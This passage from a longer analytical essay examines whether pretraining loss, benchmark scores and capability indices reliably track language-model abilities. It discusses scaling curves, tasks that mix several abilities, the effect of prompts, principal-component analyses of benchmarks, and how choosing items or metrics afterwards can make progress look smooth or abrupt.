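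Other comparisons of architectures also suggest that average loss can miss differences in ability. In *Zoology*, attention and gated-convolution models trained on the same data differed in recall, and a lower overall perplexity did not remove the gap. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a deep, narrow transformer did better on downstream tasks than a wide, shallow one with the same pretraining loss.

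### After further training

A pretrained model needs further training to become a finished assistant. Developers train it to follow instructions, and they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from a reward, to train it to solve problems. A pretrained model's value therefore depends partly on how well it responds to further training.

A model with a lower loss can even end up worse after further training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues describe a model that performed worse after instruction training than an earlier version that had seen less text in pretraining. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to change as pretraining continues.

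*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes a milder trade-off. Its experiments used one set of conversations to fine-tune copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. With more pretraining, the loss on new conversations from that set fell steadily, but the loss on a different set stopped improving or got slightly worse. However, when the resulting chat models were compared on the quality of their replies, those from late in pretraining won about half the time against the one from the end, so the extra sensitivity to the change of conversation set had little effect on this measure.

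The amount of training text may not be the cause of fragility. Researchers who study quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, had expected it to do more damage as training datasets grew. *Training dynamics impact post-training* (2025) argues that these researchers overlooked how a model is trained. If the same is true of fine-tuning, a different training schedule might avoid some of the harm Springer and colleagues found.

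Experiments designed to reach flatter minima support this possibility. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* compares three ways of reaching them: an optimiser that favours flat regions, a larger learning rate (the size of each weight update), and a shorter final period of declining learning rate. In models with 20 to 150 million parameters, all three improved results after later training and reduced forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, by up to 80 per cent. For an existing model with about a billion parameters, a short phase with the flatness-favouring optimiser reduced forgetting by 31 per cent after training on mathematics problems. Each method changes more than flatness, so the results don't prove that flatness is responsible, but they do show that developers can influence how well a model's abilities survive further training.

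Random changes to the weights can also improve a model. *Neural Thickets* (2026) defines solution density as the probability that a random change raises a model's score on a task by at least a chosen margin. In the Qwen-2.5 models, this density rose with model size, which suggests that larger models have many better versions with similar weights. But larger models usually have lower loss too, so the result does not show that solution density can differ between two models with the same loss.

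Benchmark scores can also miss differences in how models respond to training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches of a partly trained model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1 per cent of what came before. After identical instruction training, the branches scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing requests and general ability. Identical further training then gave very different results, whether it used people's preferences between answers or rewards for answers that a program could check. The study compared models with matched benchmark scores, not matched pretraining loss, but it shows that even a small difference in pretraining data can matter later.

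In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two copies of an OLMo-2 model, saved after 462 and 839 billion tokens of pretraining, each scored 3.5 per cent on a test of school mathematics. After reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, the best run from the earlier copy scored 8.5 per cent and the best run from the later copy scored 55.0 per cent. The later copy had trained on nearly twice as much text and probably had a lower loss, so in this case loss might have predicted performance after reinforcement learning better than the initial test score did.

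Loss may predict ability better when it is measured only on the most relevant text. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares three pretrained models before and after identical fine-tuning as coding agents, which edit and run programs to complete a task. It measures loss only on the tokens of decisive actions in recorded solutions. Before fine-tuning, the three models had losses of 0.149, 0.100 and 0.092 bits per byte. After it, they solved 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The models with lower loss solved more problems, but a random ranking of three models would also be correct one time in six.

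### Equal perplexity, equal capability

In their 2026 paper on small models, Lourie and colleagues argue the opposite, that a model's capabilities depend only on its pretraining loss as long as the pretraining data stays fixed. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and use it to justify choosing between architectures by loss.

The paper takes the correspondence largely from Mayilvahanan and colleagues but states it more strongly than they did. They found that architecture and other settings "generally have limited impact" on how losses relate. That limited effect may be concentrated in a few abilities. Models with the same relation between losses can also differ in accuracy, which depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

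Lourie and colleagues check the assumption for one design choice, where to put normalization layers. These layers rescale the numbers inside a transformer to keep them from growing or shrinking too much. The original design placed them after each block (post-norm), and most later models place them before it (pre-norm). They trained hundreds of models of both types, with 4 to 134 million parameters, and tested them on several tasks easy enough for small models, such as ARC Easy. Scores for both architectures followed the same trend when plotted against loss. Pre-norm was better over the range of sizes tested because it reached a given loss with less compute.

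This result supports the correspondence, but the test was easy. Pre-norm and post-norm models use the same attention mechanism and do almost the same computation on each token. The main known difference is that post-norm is harder to train, so there was little reason to expect one would be better at facts and the other at reasoning. A more demanding test would compare dense with sparse models, or attention with convolutions, on tasks that require calculation or recall. Models with 134 million parameters are too small for many of those tasks.

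The researchers recommend testing the correspondence in every new comparison of architectures, since running a few benchmarks takes far less compute than pretraining. They also say that it fails when the data changes, as in the experiments of Shin and colleagues.

### What better tuning can explain

Most of the experiments by Lourie and colleagues concern hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters using random combinations of settings, fitted a scaling law to the best results, and checked it on larger models. With four combinations at each size, they found no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. A law was clearly visible with 64 combinations but accurate only with 256.

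Small models are harder to tune because fewer combinations of settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations has a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one that good for the smaller model (1 − 0.921⁴) and a 73 per cent chance for the larger one. Part of the measured improvement with size would then come from luckier choices of settings.

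This is a good explanation for many failures to find scaling laws in small models. It is also a reason to doubt comparisons between architectures where researchers tried only a few settings for each, because the one that looks better may just be easier to tune.

Poor tuning does not explain why a task score fails to follow the loss. If the correspondence holds, bad settings raise a model's loss and lower its score together, so the model stays on the same curve as well-tuned models. The earlier study by Lourie and colleagues plotted its 28 irregular tasks against loss, not compute, so mixed training corpora, small tests and tasks too hard for the models are more likely causes than poor tuning. If bad settings did move models off the curve, they would help to explain the irregular tasks, but the correspondence would then fail for settings it is supposed to cover.

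### Are the exceptions real?

Whether the optimisation results contradict the correspondence between loss and capability depends on what counts as a capability. Near the minimum loss, the models that Liu and colleagues compared would give nearly the same answers to any prompt that resembled their training text. The differences showed up when the researchers fitted a classifier to the models' representations or trained the models further. The results are therefore compatible with the claim that loss determines what a pretrained model can do when prompted, but they contradict the broader claim that loss also determines what the model can readily learn. The largest gap between models of the same size came from a training objective designed to produce a gap, and nobody has shown one as large between two sensible ways of training a large language model.

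*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* reports a result that is more troublesome for the narrower claim. As models were pretrained, their loss fell gradually, but their generalisation to new situations swung back and forth, and some intermediate checkpoints generalised better at reasoning than the final one. Architecture and training corpus were the same throughout. Each checkpoint had most recently seen different text, which might have a lasting effect, as it did in the branches studied by Lu and colleagues. If that explains the swings, the correspondence would hold only between models trained on the same data in the same order, and would apply to far fewer comparisons.

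The sparsity results are the best candidates for a real exception. They concern the models' own answers as well as their ability to learn, they don't depend on a change of training data, and there is a clear reason why extra experts should help more with facts than with calculations. Loss can still be useful for comparing sparse models with the same balance between total and active parameters, because an improvement in one of them may well help with facts and calculations alike. But using loss to choose that balance is risky, because the model with the lowest loss may have more experts and use less computation per token than is best for reasoning.

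## Is a benchmark task a single ability?

Two sparse models can reach the same average loss, one by storing more facts and the other by calculating better. Two models can also get the same score on a benchmark task through different abilities, because most tasks require several at once. Gwern objected to task curves because nobody had shown that the tasks were atomic, meaning that each required only one ability. Researchers can test this objection by examining what each task requires.

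### One word problem, two models

A model has to get several things right to solve the problem "A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each and sells 57 rolls. How many are left?" It has to understand that there are 14 rolls on every tray, not 14 altogether. It has to decide to multiply and then subtract, and it has to calculate 6 × 14 = 84 and 84 − 57 = 27. Finally, it has to write "27" in a form that the scoring program accepts. The invented figures below give the chance that each of two models gets each part right, assuming that mistakes are independent.

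| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 95% | 95% |
| Planning | 90% | 40% |
| Calculation | 40% | 90% |
| Answer format | 95% | 95% |
| Whole problem | 32% | 32% |
| Whole problem, with a calculator | 81% | 36% |

Models A and B have the same score but opposite weaknesses. An error-free calculator would raise A's score by 49 points and B's by only 4.

The parts can be divided further. Multiplying 6 by 14 requires carrying a digit, but multiplying 6 by 11 does not, so a model that has not learned to carry will get some items in the same task right and others wrong. Gwern described this regress. A benchmark divides into tasks, a task into items and an item into steps, and the parts are not guaranteed to improve together at any level.

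Real benchmark tasks can require more than one ability. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 BIG-bench tasks that Suzgun and colleagues selected in 2022 because the best models still scored no higher than the average human rater. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the selection left out tasks with more than three subtasks, so those that remained could still have two or three. *Chain of Code* (2023) describes some of the 23 tasks as tests of understanding language, some as tests of working with numbers, and others as both. In Object Counting, for instance, a model must recognise which things on a list belong to a category and then add them up. *Watch Your Steps* (2024) describes about half the tasks as a general strategy that relies on simpler routines, such as looking up which sport a player or a phrase belongs to.

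People made these divisions, and a model may solve the tasks in some other way. The quantization model's skills are one candidate for indivisible parts, but its supporters have identified them only roughly and in one small language model.

A forecaster may not need to keep dividing a task until each part tests a single ability. If an ability matters for only 2 per cent of a task's items, its sudden appearance can raise accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Dividing a benchmark more finely therefore limits how much a hidden jump can change the overall score, though the jump may still be important, because those 2 per cent may be the items a user cares about.

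### Easy and hard questions

A benchmark score can also stay flat because performance rises on some questions while it falls on others. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 public models on six multiple-choice tasks where accuracy stays flat over a range of training compute and then rises. One was MMLU, with 14,042 questions, and the others came from BIG-bench.

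They scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the right option's share of the probability that the model gave to all the options. The best possible score is 0, and a model that gives four options equal probability scores −0.56. To measure each question's difficulty, they averaged its scores across all models below the scale at which accuracy began to rise sharply. They then sorted the questions by difficulty into groups of equal size.

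Scores on the hardest questions got worse with scale before they improved. Scores on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again, and the second improvement began at roughly the scale where overall accuracy began to rise sharply. The invented figures below show how the changes in the two groups can cancel out.

| Model size | p on easy questions | p on hard questions | Score, easy | Score, hard | Average |
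|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Small | 0.40 | 0.13 | −0.36 | −0.76 | −0.56 |
| Medium | 0.31 | 0.20 | −0.48 | −0.64 | −0.56 |
| Large | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.04 | −0.30 | −0.17 |

Some of the real changes in probability between model sizes are large. One question in the easiest MMLU group asks which of four products comes from cacao seeds. Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters gave the right answer, "chocolate", probabilities of 0.37, 0.71 and 0.32. A question in the hardest group asks which of two harmless acts was morally wrong. The same models gave the right answer, "neither", probabilities of 0.48, 0.06 and 0.29. All three had trained on the same text in the same order. These questions are not typical, because Wu and Lo picked them to illustrate the pattern.

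The proposed explanation for hard questions is that something in them misleads models of intermediate size. One physics item asks where heat "doesn't flow". On average, smaller models assigned a probability of 0.29 to the option that would be right without the word "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct option. For easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest double descent as the explanation but did not test it. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

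The sorting itself may produce part of the pattern. Suppose small models can't answer any of the questions but share a bias, such as favoring the first option. Questions where the bias happens to give the right answer will be sorted into the easy group, and the rest into the hard group. As the bias fades in larger models, scores will fall on the easy group and rise on the hard group, even if the questions are equally difficult. One of the easiest MMLU questions asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The small models' average probabilities fell steadily from 0.44 for the first option, which was correct, to 0.09 for the last. This looks more like a bias toward earlier options than an ability to answer the question.

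Wu and Lo also sorted the questions of three tasks whose scores rise steadily with scale, including ARC and HellaSwag. They found no opposite trends, so sorting alone is not enough to create the pattern. But on those tasks even small models can answer some questions without guessing, so luck has less effect.

The pattern also depends on the measure. When Wu and Lo used the right option's probability without dividing it by the total for all options, scores on the arithmetic and Persian question-answering tasks no longer fell at any scale. When they used accuracy, scores on the hardest questions dropped to nearly zero and did not clearly recover before overall performance took off. In their appendix, they describe two of the six tasks the other way round, with the U-shape on the easy questions, though this may be a slip. There is better evidence that the models' answers changed a great deal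 while the overall score stayed flat than that difficulty explains the changes.

### Curves that depend on the prompt

Even for a fixed set of items and a fixed set of models, the curve depends on how the researcher asks the questions. In Web of Lies, the task on which step-by-step prompting turned PaLM's flat curve into a steep one, a model reads a chain of claims. A simple example would be "Ana tells the truth. Ben says Ana lies. Cleo says Ben lies. Does Cleo tell the truth?" Each answer depends on the one before, and two mistakes cancel out. If a model handles each of n links correctly with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that its final answer is right is

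P = ½ × [1 + (2q − 1)ⁿ]

For five links, P is 50 per cent when q is 0.5 and only 54 per cent when q is 0.8. It reaches 80 per cent at 0.95 and 95 per cent at 0.99. On a test of 250 questions the standard error is about 3 points, so a score near 50 per cent is not enough to tell whether a model guesses at every link or gets each link right 80 per cent of the time.

With the ordinary prompt, the model has to work through the whole chain before it writes its first word. With the step-by-step prompt, it can write down whether Ben tells the truth and use that result for Cleo. The two prompts therefore measure different things, even though the questions are the same. The flat curve that Suzgun and colleagues found with the ordinary prompt showed that PaLM could not answer immediately at any size, but not that the larger models were unable to follow a chain of claims. In general, a low score is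 evidence about a model and a prompt together, and an untried prompt may work better.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found the same dependence in tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones. With the original prompts, the scores of PaLM models with 1 to 540 billion parameters fell with size on four of the eleven tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. When the researchers added one worked example to the prompt, three of the four falling curves became U-shaped and the other became flat.

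Wei and colleagues suggest that each of these tasks contains a "distractor task" that a model has to ignore. In one example, the model is given an instruction to treat numbers as text and not compute anything, and then has to give the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9, but a model that adds the numbers gets 1107 and answers 1. Under this hypothesis, a small model can neither add nor follow the instruction, a medium-sized one can only add, and a large one can do both. The medium-sized model would then score lower than the small one because it is better at addition. The researchers call the hypothesis speculative and did not measure the distractor tasks separately.

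Adding step-by-step examples to the prompts changed the curves again. PaLM models of every size became almost perfect on a logic task called Modus Tollens. On four other tasks, performance now rose with model size, although on one of them this was only because the smallest models had got worse. Some of the change may be due to the scoring method, which also had to change because the models wrote an answer instead of ranking the given options.

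Writing out steps is itself an ability that depends on scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists several prompting and training methods that do not improve results until a model reaches a certain size. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the largest improvement in arithmetic came from the biggest PaLM model on GSM8K, where accuracy with ordinary prompting stayed fairly flat as models grew. If accuracy with step-by-step prompting rises steeply with model size, the rise may therefore reflect better reasoning, better use of written steps, or both.

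The abilities a benchmark task measures may depend on the prompt. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) predicted models' GSM8K scores from their scores on other benchmarks, once with ordinary prompts and once with step-by-step prompts. With step-by-step prompts, the fitted formula gave much more weight to MMLU and to HumanEval, a test of programming. The weights show only which scores are correlated, but the change would be hard to explain if GSM8K measured the same single ability under both prompts.

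A high score can also mislead. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) describes a geometric shapes task in which the answer is always "triangle" if the question contains three of the commands that draw a line. A model can use this rule without working out the shape. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* reports that step-by-step examples with invalid reasoning improved scores on BIG-Bench Hard nearly as much as valid ones, so the improvement need not come from models copying the logic of the examples. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites several studies in which scores shifted drastically when a question was paraphrased or the names in an arithmetic problem were changed, though a person who could solve the original problem would hardly notice the change.

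### The evidence for a single dimension

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest. If tasks were arbitrary mixtures of unrelated abilities, one would expect each model to be good at some benchmarks and poor at others.

Researchers use principal component analysis to measure how much benchmark scores vary together. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Each later component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Ruan and colleagues analysed 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which covered knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and understanding of several languages. The first component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together explained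 about 97 per cent. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

Suppose, as a simplification, that T benchmarks have equal variance and that every pair has the same correlation r. The first component then explains a share of

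[1 + (T − 1) × r] / T

When the first component explains 80 per cent of the variance in scores across eight benchmarks, the correlation between any two is about 0.77. On a benchmark where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the remaining 20 per cent of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 20 × √0.2, or about 9 points. Two models with the same overall level could easily differ by that much on one benchmark.

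Other studies also find one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes a factor analysis (a related method) of 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance, and a statistical check found no need for a second. Ruan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which one factor explained 85 per cent, and another in which it took three factors to explain 82 per cent.

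The first component explained less of the variance, about half, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The analysis covered newer benchmarks, including tests of advanced mathematics and computer use. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the most similar cases, which may have made the data look more regular than they are.

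The second component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", was only borderline significant but interpretable. Models with high values tended to do well on tasks where a model acts as an agent, such as using a computer, and poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

### Deep or contingent

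Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant dimension, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each has to be developed separately, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

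Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on training data for particular industries might be stronger evidence, since they would have less need for such data if improvement in one area carried over to others. But they might buy it even if improvement does carry over.

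The results of Ruan and colleagues fit the deep view somewhat better. Their main analysis used models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so developers had done less to improve particular skills, and the first component was still very large. But the results also fit a possibility between the two worlds, in which more compute and text improve many separate abilities at once without special work on each. Developers would then see general progress even though there was no general ability.

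A good test would use a benchmark that measures something unusual, with questions that models have not seen in training. If its scores also followed the first component, the deep explanation would be more plausible. Epoch AI points out that outsiders do not know what is unusual for a model, because they do not know what it trained on. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also tend to get more attention, which could bias the choice of test.

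### Why correlated tasks need not be atomic

Height and vocabulary are different traits, but they correlate strongly in a sample of children aged 2 to 16 because both increase with age. Among children born in the same month, the correlation would be much weaker. Differences in scale may inflate correlations between language models' abilities in the same way.

Suppose that a model's score on each of eight tests is the sum of a shared part that depends on scale, with a variance of 4, and a part specific to that test, with a variance of 1. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.8, and the first principal component explains 82.5 per cent of the variance. Among models of the same scale, the shared part doesn't vary, so the correlation is zero and the first principal component explains only 12.5 per cent. The tests measure the same abilities in both comparisons, and only the choice of models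 has changed.

A single dimension can't establish that a task is atomic, because it shows only that abilities improve in a similar order from one model to the next, not that they improve at the same time. Suppose that all models learn to read problems first, then to calculate and then to plan. The number of skills a model has would describe it completely, but a task that requires all three would not be atomic, because the skills appear at different scales.

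The correlations are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the regress, in which abilities come in a different order in every model family and results from one family are of little use for predicting another. The dominant component suggests that the order does not vary this much between families, at least for the kinds of ability that benchmarks cover.

### A smooth index and an abrupt score

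The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one number for each model. The best score has risen steadily, and Epoch AI puts its growth at 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier estimate was about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before.

The score on a single benchmark can rise much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In September the foundation measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent. At 14 points a year, the index would rise by about 7 points in those six months.

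A one-dimensional account can accommodate both facts. Suppose that a benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve,

score = 1 / (1 + exp[−k × (C − D)])

where C is the model's index value, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and k is the steepness of the curve. The log-odds of the score, ln[score / (1 − score)], are then k × (C − D). A rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent takes the log-odds from −5.3 to 0.5. If C rises by 7 points, k must be about 0.83. With one fifth of that steepness, the same progress on the index would have raised the score from 0.5 per cent to only 1.6. A forecaster in March could not have estimated k reliably from scores so close to zero, so the steady index gave no warning of how fast this benchmark would move.

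Like an average over tasks, Epoch AI's index can stay smooth because scores on its benchmarks rise at different times. Its scale is also arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to one model and 150 to another, and a rise from 150 to 155 may not represent as much progress as one from 130 to 135.

Models with equal values on the index do not necessarily have equal abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July 2026, have values of 161.1 and 161.6, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either value. If they differ along the Claudiness dimension as earlier models from the two companies did, each would be better for some jobs, and the index could not show which ones.

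The software around the model also affects the ARC-AGI-3 result. The 62.7 per cent comes from the foundation's standard set-up, which it uses to compare models from different companies. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. As with Web of Lies, the score measures a model together with a way of using it.

### What benchmarks validly measure

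Psychologists have long had to infer traits such as intelligence from test answers. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the trait it is supposed to measure. Kearns argues that AI researchers need the same concept, because users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular set of problems. Errors in the answer key, test questions in the training data and selective reporting by companies can all make scores a poor measure of that ability.

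Kearns argues that when factor models from psychology are used to estimate language models' abilities from many benchmark scores, the main factor mostly reflects how large the language models are. These factor models have no term for size, because human populations have nothing equivalent. He also regards the first component that Ruan and colleagues extract from benchmark scores as a proxy for scale.

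His method separates a language model's size from its abilities. It assumes that size influences abilities and that abilities determine scores, apart from measurement error. On a large set of public results from BIG-Bench Hard tasks, this structure fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model, after allowing for the number of parameters in each statistical model, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues. These results support the view that much of the dominant factor comes from scale, although a language model's parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training text.

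No statistical method can separate abilities that every question requires in the same proportions. If a mathematics test consists entirely of word problems like the one about the baker, factor analysis of the scores cannot separate planning from calculation. A researcher would have to write new questions that change one part without changing the others. "What is 6 × 14 − 57?" removes most of the reading and all of the planning, while a question that asks only which operations to perform removes the calculation. Models A and B, which both scored 32 per cent on the original problem, would then score clearly differently.

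## When does choosing the data afterwards make progress look smooth?

Most tasks mix several abilities, so a researcher who wants to study one of them has to select items. A researcher who already knows how every model did can select items that make an abrupt rise look smooth, or the reverse. Suppose six models take a ten-item test, and each used ten times as much training compute as the one before, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ operations. The first model solves one item, and the next two each add one more. The fourth model, trained with 10²³ operations, adds five, and the last two add one each.

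| Items counted | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10% | 20% | 30% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Six, one for each scale | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| Seven, without those first solved at 21, 22 and 24 | 14% | 14% | 14% | 86% | 86% | 100% |

All three rows come from the same answers. The full test shows a 50-point jump, the six-item version shows no jump, and the seven-item version shows a 71-point jump after a flat stretch.

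Nobody could have picked out the second row before a model reached scale 23. At scale 22, seven items are still unsolved, and the results don't show which of them the next model will solve. An analyst who kept the three solved items and added three of the other seven would have 35 choices. Only five of these contain exactly one item that the next model solves, which would raise the score from 50 to 67 per cent at scale 23. The score would rise from 50 to 83 per cent with 20 of the others and from 50 to 100 with the remaining ten, so 30 of the 35 choices would have shown a jump.

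The second row also makes forecasting look easier than it was. Extending 17, 33 and 50 per cent in a straight line gives 67 per cent, which is correct. But a forecaster at scale 22 had scores of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and would have predicted 40 per cent when the actual score was 80 per cent.

### What an analyst can choose

Ten items can form 1,023 subsets, and ten of those give a perfectly straight rising line. A researcher can select whole tasks from a benchmark in the same way, or change the metric. The choice of validation text also affects plots of score against loss. When Lourie and colleagues replaced web pages with code as the validation text, a different training corpus came out ahead.

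The range of scales studied can also make progress look smooth, and its effect is easier to overlook. In the example, the full score rises by ten points at every step except the one from scale 22 to 23, so a study that covered only the scales on one side of that step would find steady progress. The range can also change the direction of a trend. On Hindsight Neglect, a task about whether a past bet was a good decision regardless of its result, performance had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed that trend, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A study that ended one model earlier would have supported the conclusion that larger models do worse on the task.

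Researchers may have good reasons for such choices. When Gadre and colleagues looked for model designs to use in their scaling study, they left out a group of small models, trained with 5.2 × 10¹⁶ to 5.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, whose loss was below the trend. They suspected that these models did better because they had received more weight updates than other models trained with similar compute. The explanation is plausible, but they looked for it after seeing that the models did not fit the trend.

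Choosing among four metrics, three validation texts, three ranges of scale and any subset of the ten items gives more than 36,000 possible curves. A researcher who tries only a few dozen and publishes the clearest may get an unusually smooth one without meaning to mislead anybody.

### Smooth curves for tasks that jumped

In the exchange of September 2022, Gwern objected that Perez and Nanda had shown smooth likelihood curves only for tasks whose scores jumped. He compared this to the Wason selection test, a puzzle in which people check a rule by turning over cards. Most choose the cards that could confirm the rule and neglect one that could refute it. Here, the neglected cases are tasks where the likelihood rose smoothly and no jump followed.

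An invented example shows why the tasks whose scores don't jump matter. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, and scores on ten of them will jump with the next model. Suppose also that the likelihood of the right answer has been rising smoothly on all ten. If it has also been rising smoothly on 171 of the other 190 tasks, only 10 of the 181 tasks with a smooth rise will jump. That is 5.5 per cent, hardly better than the 5 per cent a forecaster would get by picking tasks at random. If it has been rising smoothly on only 19 of the other tasks, 10 of 29 will jump, or 34 per cent. Plots of the ten jumping tasks would look the same in both cases.

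Gwern suspected that the truth was closer to the first case. The same comparison is needed to test Perez and Nanda's narrower claim, that the trend shows whether a behaviour will eventually appear. A forecaster would have to know how often the likelihood of a behaviour rises across several model sizes and then levels off before the behaviour appears.

### Metrics chosen in hindsight

A similar argument about metrics followed in 2023, when *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* made several jumps disappear by giving partial credit. Gwern replied that the designers of the BIG-bench tasks had chosen accuracy before they knew how scores would change with scale, and that accuracy often corresponds to what users want. He argued that critics of emergence had picked metrics such as edit distance to explain away jumps they already knew about. He asked what those metrics had successfully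 predicted in the two and a half years since people first proposed them.

Another participant pointed out that one can always rescale a rising curve to make it straight. In the ten-item example, relabeling the scores 10, 20, 30, 80, 90 and 100 as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 is enough. But an analyst at scale 22 would have no reason to relabel a score of 80 as 4, so the rescaling is useless for prediction.

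A defender of the smoother metrics answered that partial credit is a natural idea that somebody could have had without knowing about emergence. He suggested that schools often mark answers only as right or wrong because this is easy and because examiners cannot see what probability a student gave to each answer. He accepted a weak presumption in favour of accuracy, since it came first. He also predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would continue to show progress without jumps on most new benchmarks.

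This is a good reply to the charge that the metrics are arbitrary. Relabelling requires a separate number for every score, whereas edit distance and the Brier score are fixed formulas that may fail on the next task. But Gwern was right that smoothing old results is not prediction. The proposed test is also too easy to pass because, as Du and colleagues pointed out, a model's Brier score can improve even if it cannot tell which answers are right. A forecaster would learn more by fixing the metric and tasks first, then checking whether small models' values on that metric predict a large model's accuracy.

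### What a forecaster can select beforehand

Before the large model exists, a forecaster can't use its results to select questions, but can still use the questions' content and smaller models' results on them.

An analyst could have produced the straight line in the example honestly by selecting items for their content. Suppose the five items solved at scale 23 all ask for the product of two three-digit numbers, and each of the others tests something different. Anyone who read the questions could have decided in advance to count the five multiplication items as one. The analyst would have to record that decision before the results came in, because with ten varied questions it is easy to find a description that fits whichever items an analyst wants to keep. Even then, the line would predict only how many of the six abilities the next model has, not which ones.

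Choosing data by small models' results is more common. Hu and colleagues use two problems from the programming test HumanEval to give a reason for it. Models of six sizes solved them at the following rates.

| Parameters (billions) | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.4% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 35.1% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 36.3% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 | 56.8% | 0.19% |
| 1.5 | 79.7% | 0.81% |

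From 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the success rate on the harder problem grew thirteenfold, but the harder problem contributed only 0.4 of the 22 points by which the average of the two rose. Once the success rate on the easier problem is close to 100 per cent, any further progress has to come from the harder one, and the average contains almost no information about progress on that problem. Sorting problems by difficulty avoids this, and requires only small models.

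Small models give no information about items that none of them can solve. If a forecaster drops those items, the forecast covers only abilities that have already begun to appear and leaves out the ones most likely to come as a surprise.

### Seventeen of 46 tasks

When predicting average error, Gadre and colleagues kept only the 17 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 or more points above chance. They wanted to measure signal instead of noise. This rule did not depend on the results of the model they wanted to predict, which had 6.9 billion parameters.

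Tasks with fewer questions are more likely to qualify under this rule by luck. Gadre and colleagues trained models of this size on eight different amounts of text from each of three corpora, so every task had 24 chances to qualify. If 24 models guessed independently on 100 yes-or-no questions, the chance that at least one would get at least 60 right is about 50 per cent. With 1,000 questions, the chance that any would get at least 600 right is practically zero. Models trained on similar text do not guess independently, which lowers the 50 per cent figure, but a few of the 17 tasks could still have qualified partly by luck.

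The researchers fitted their exponential curve, which has three constants, to only six models, so a single model can change the forecast a great deal. Their best forecast, for the model trained on RedPajama, was off by 0.05 per cent of the true error rate. Without the largest of the six models, which has 1.4 billion parameters, it was off by 10.64 per cent. If the true error rate was 50 per cent, the forecasts missed by 0.025 and 5.3 percentage points.

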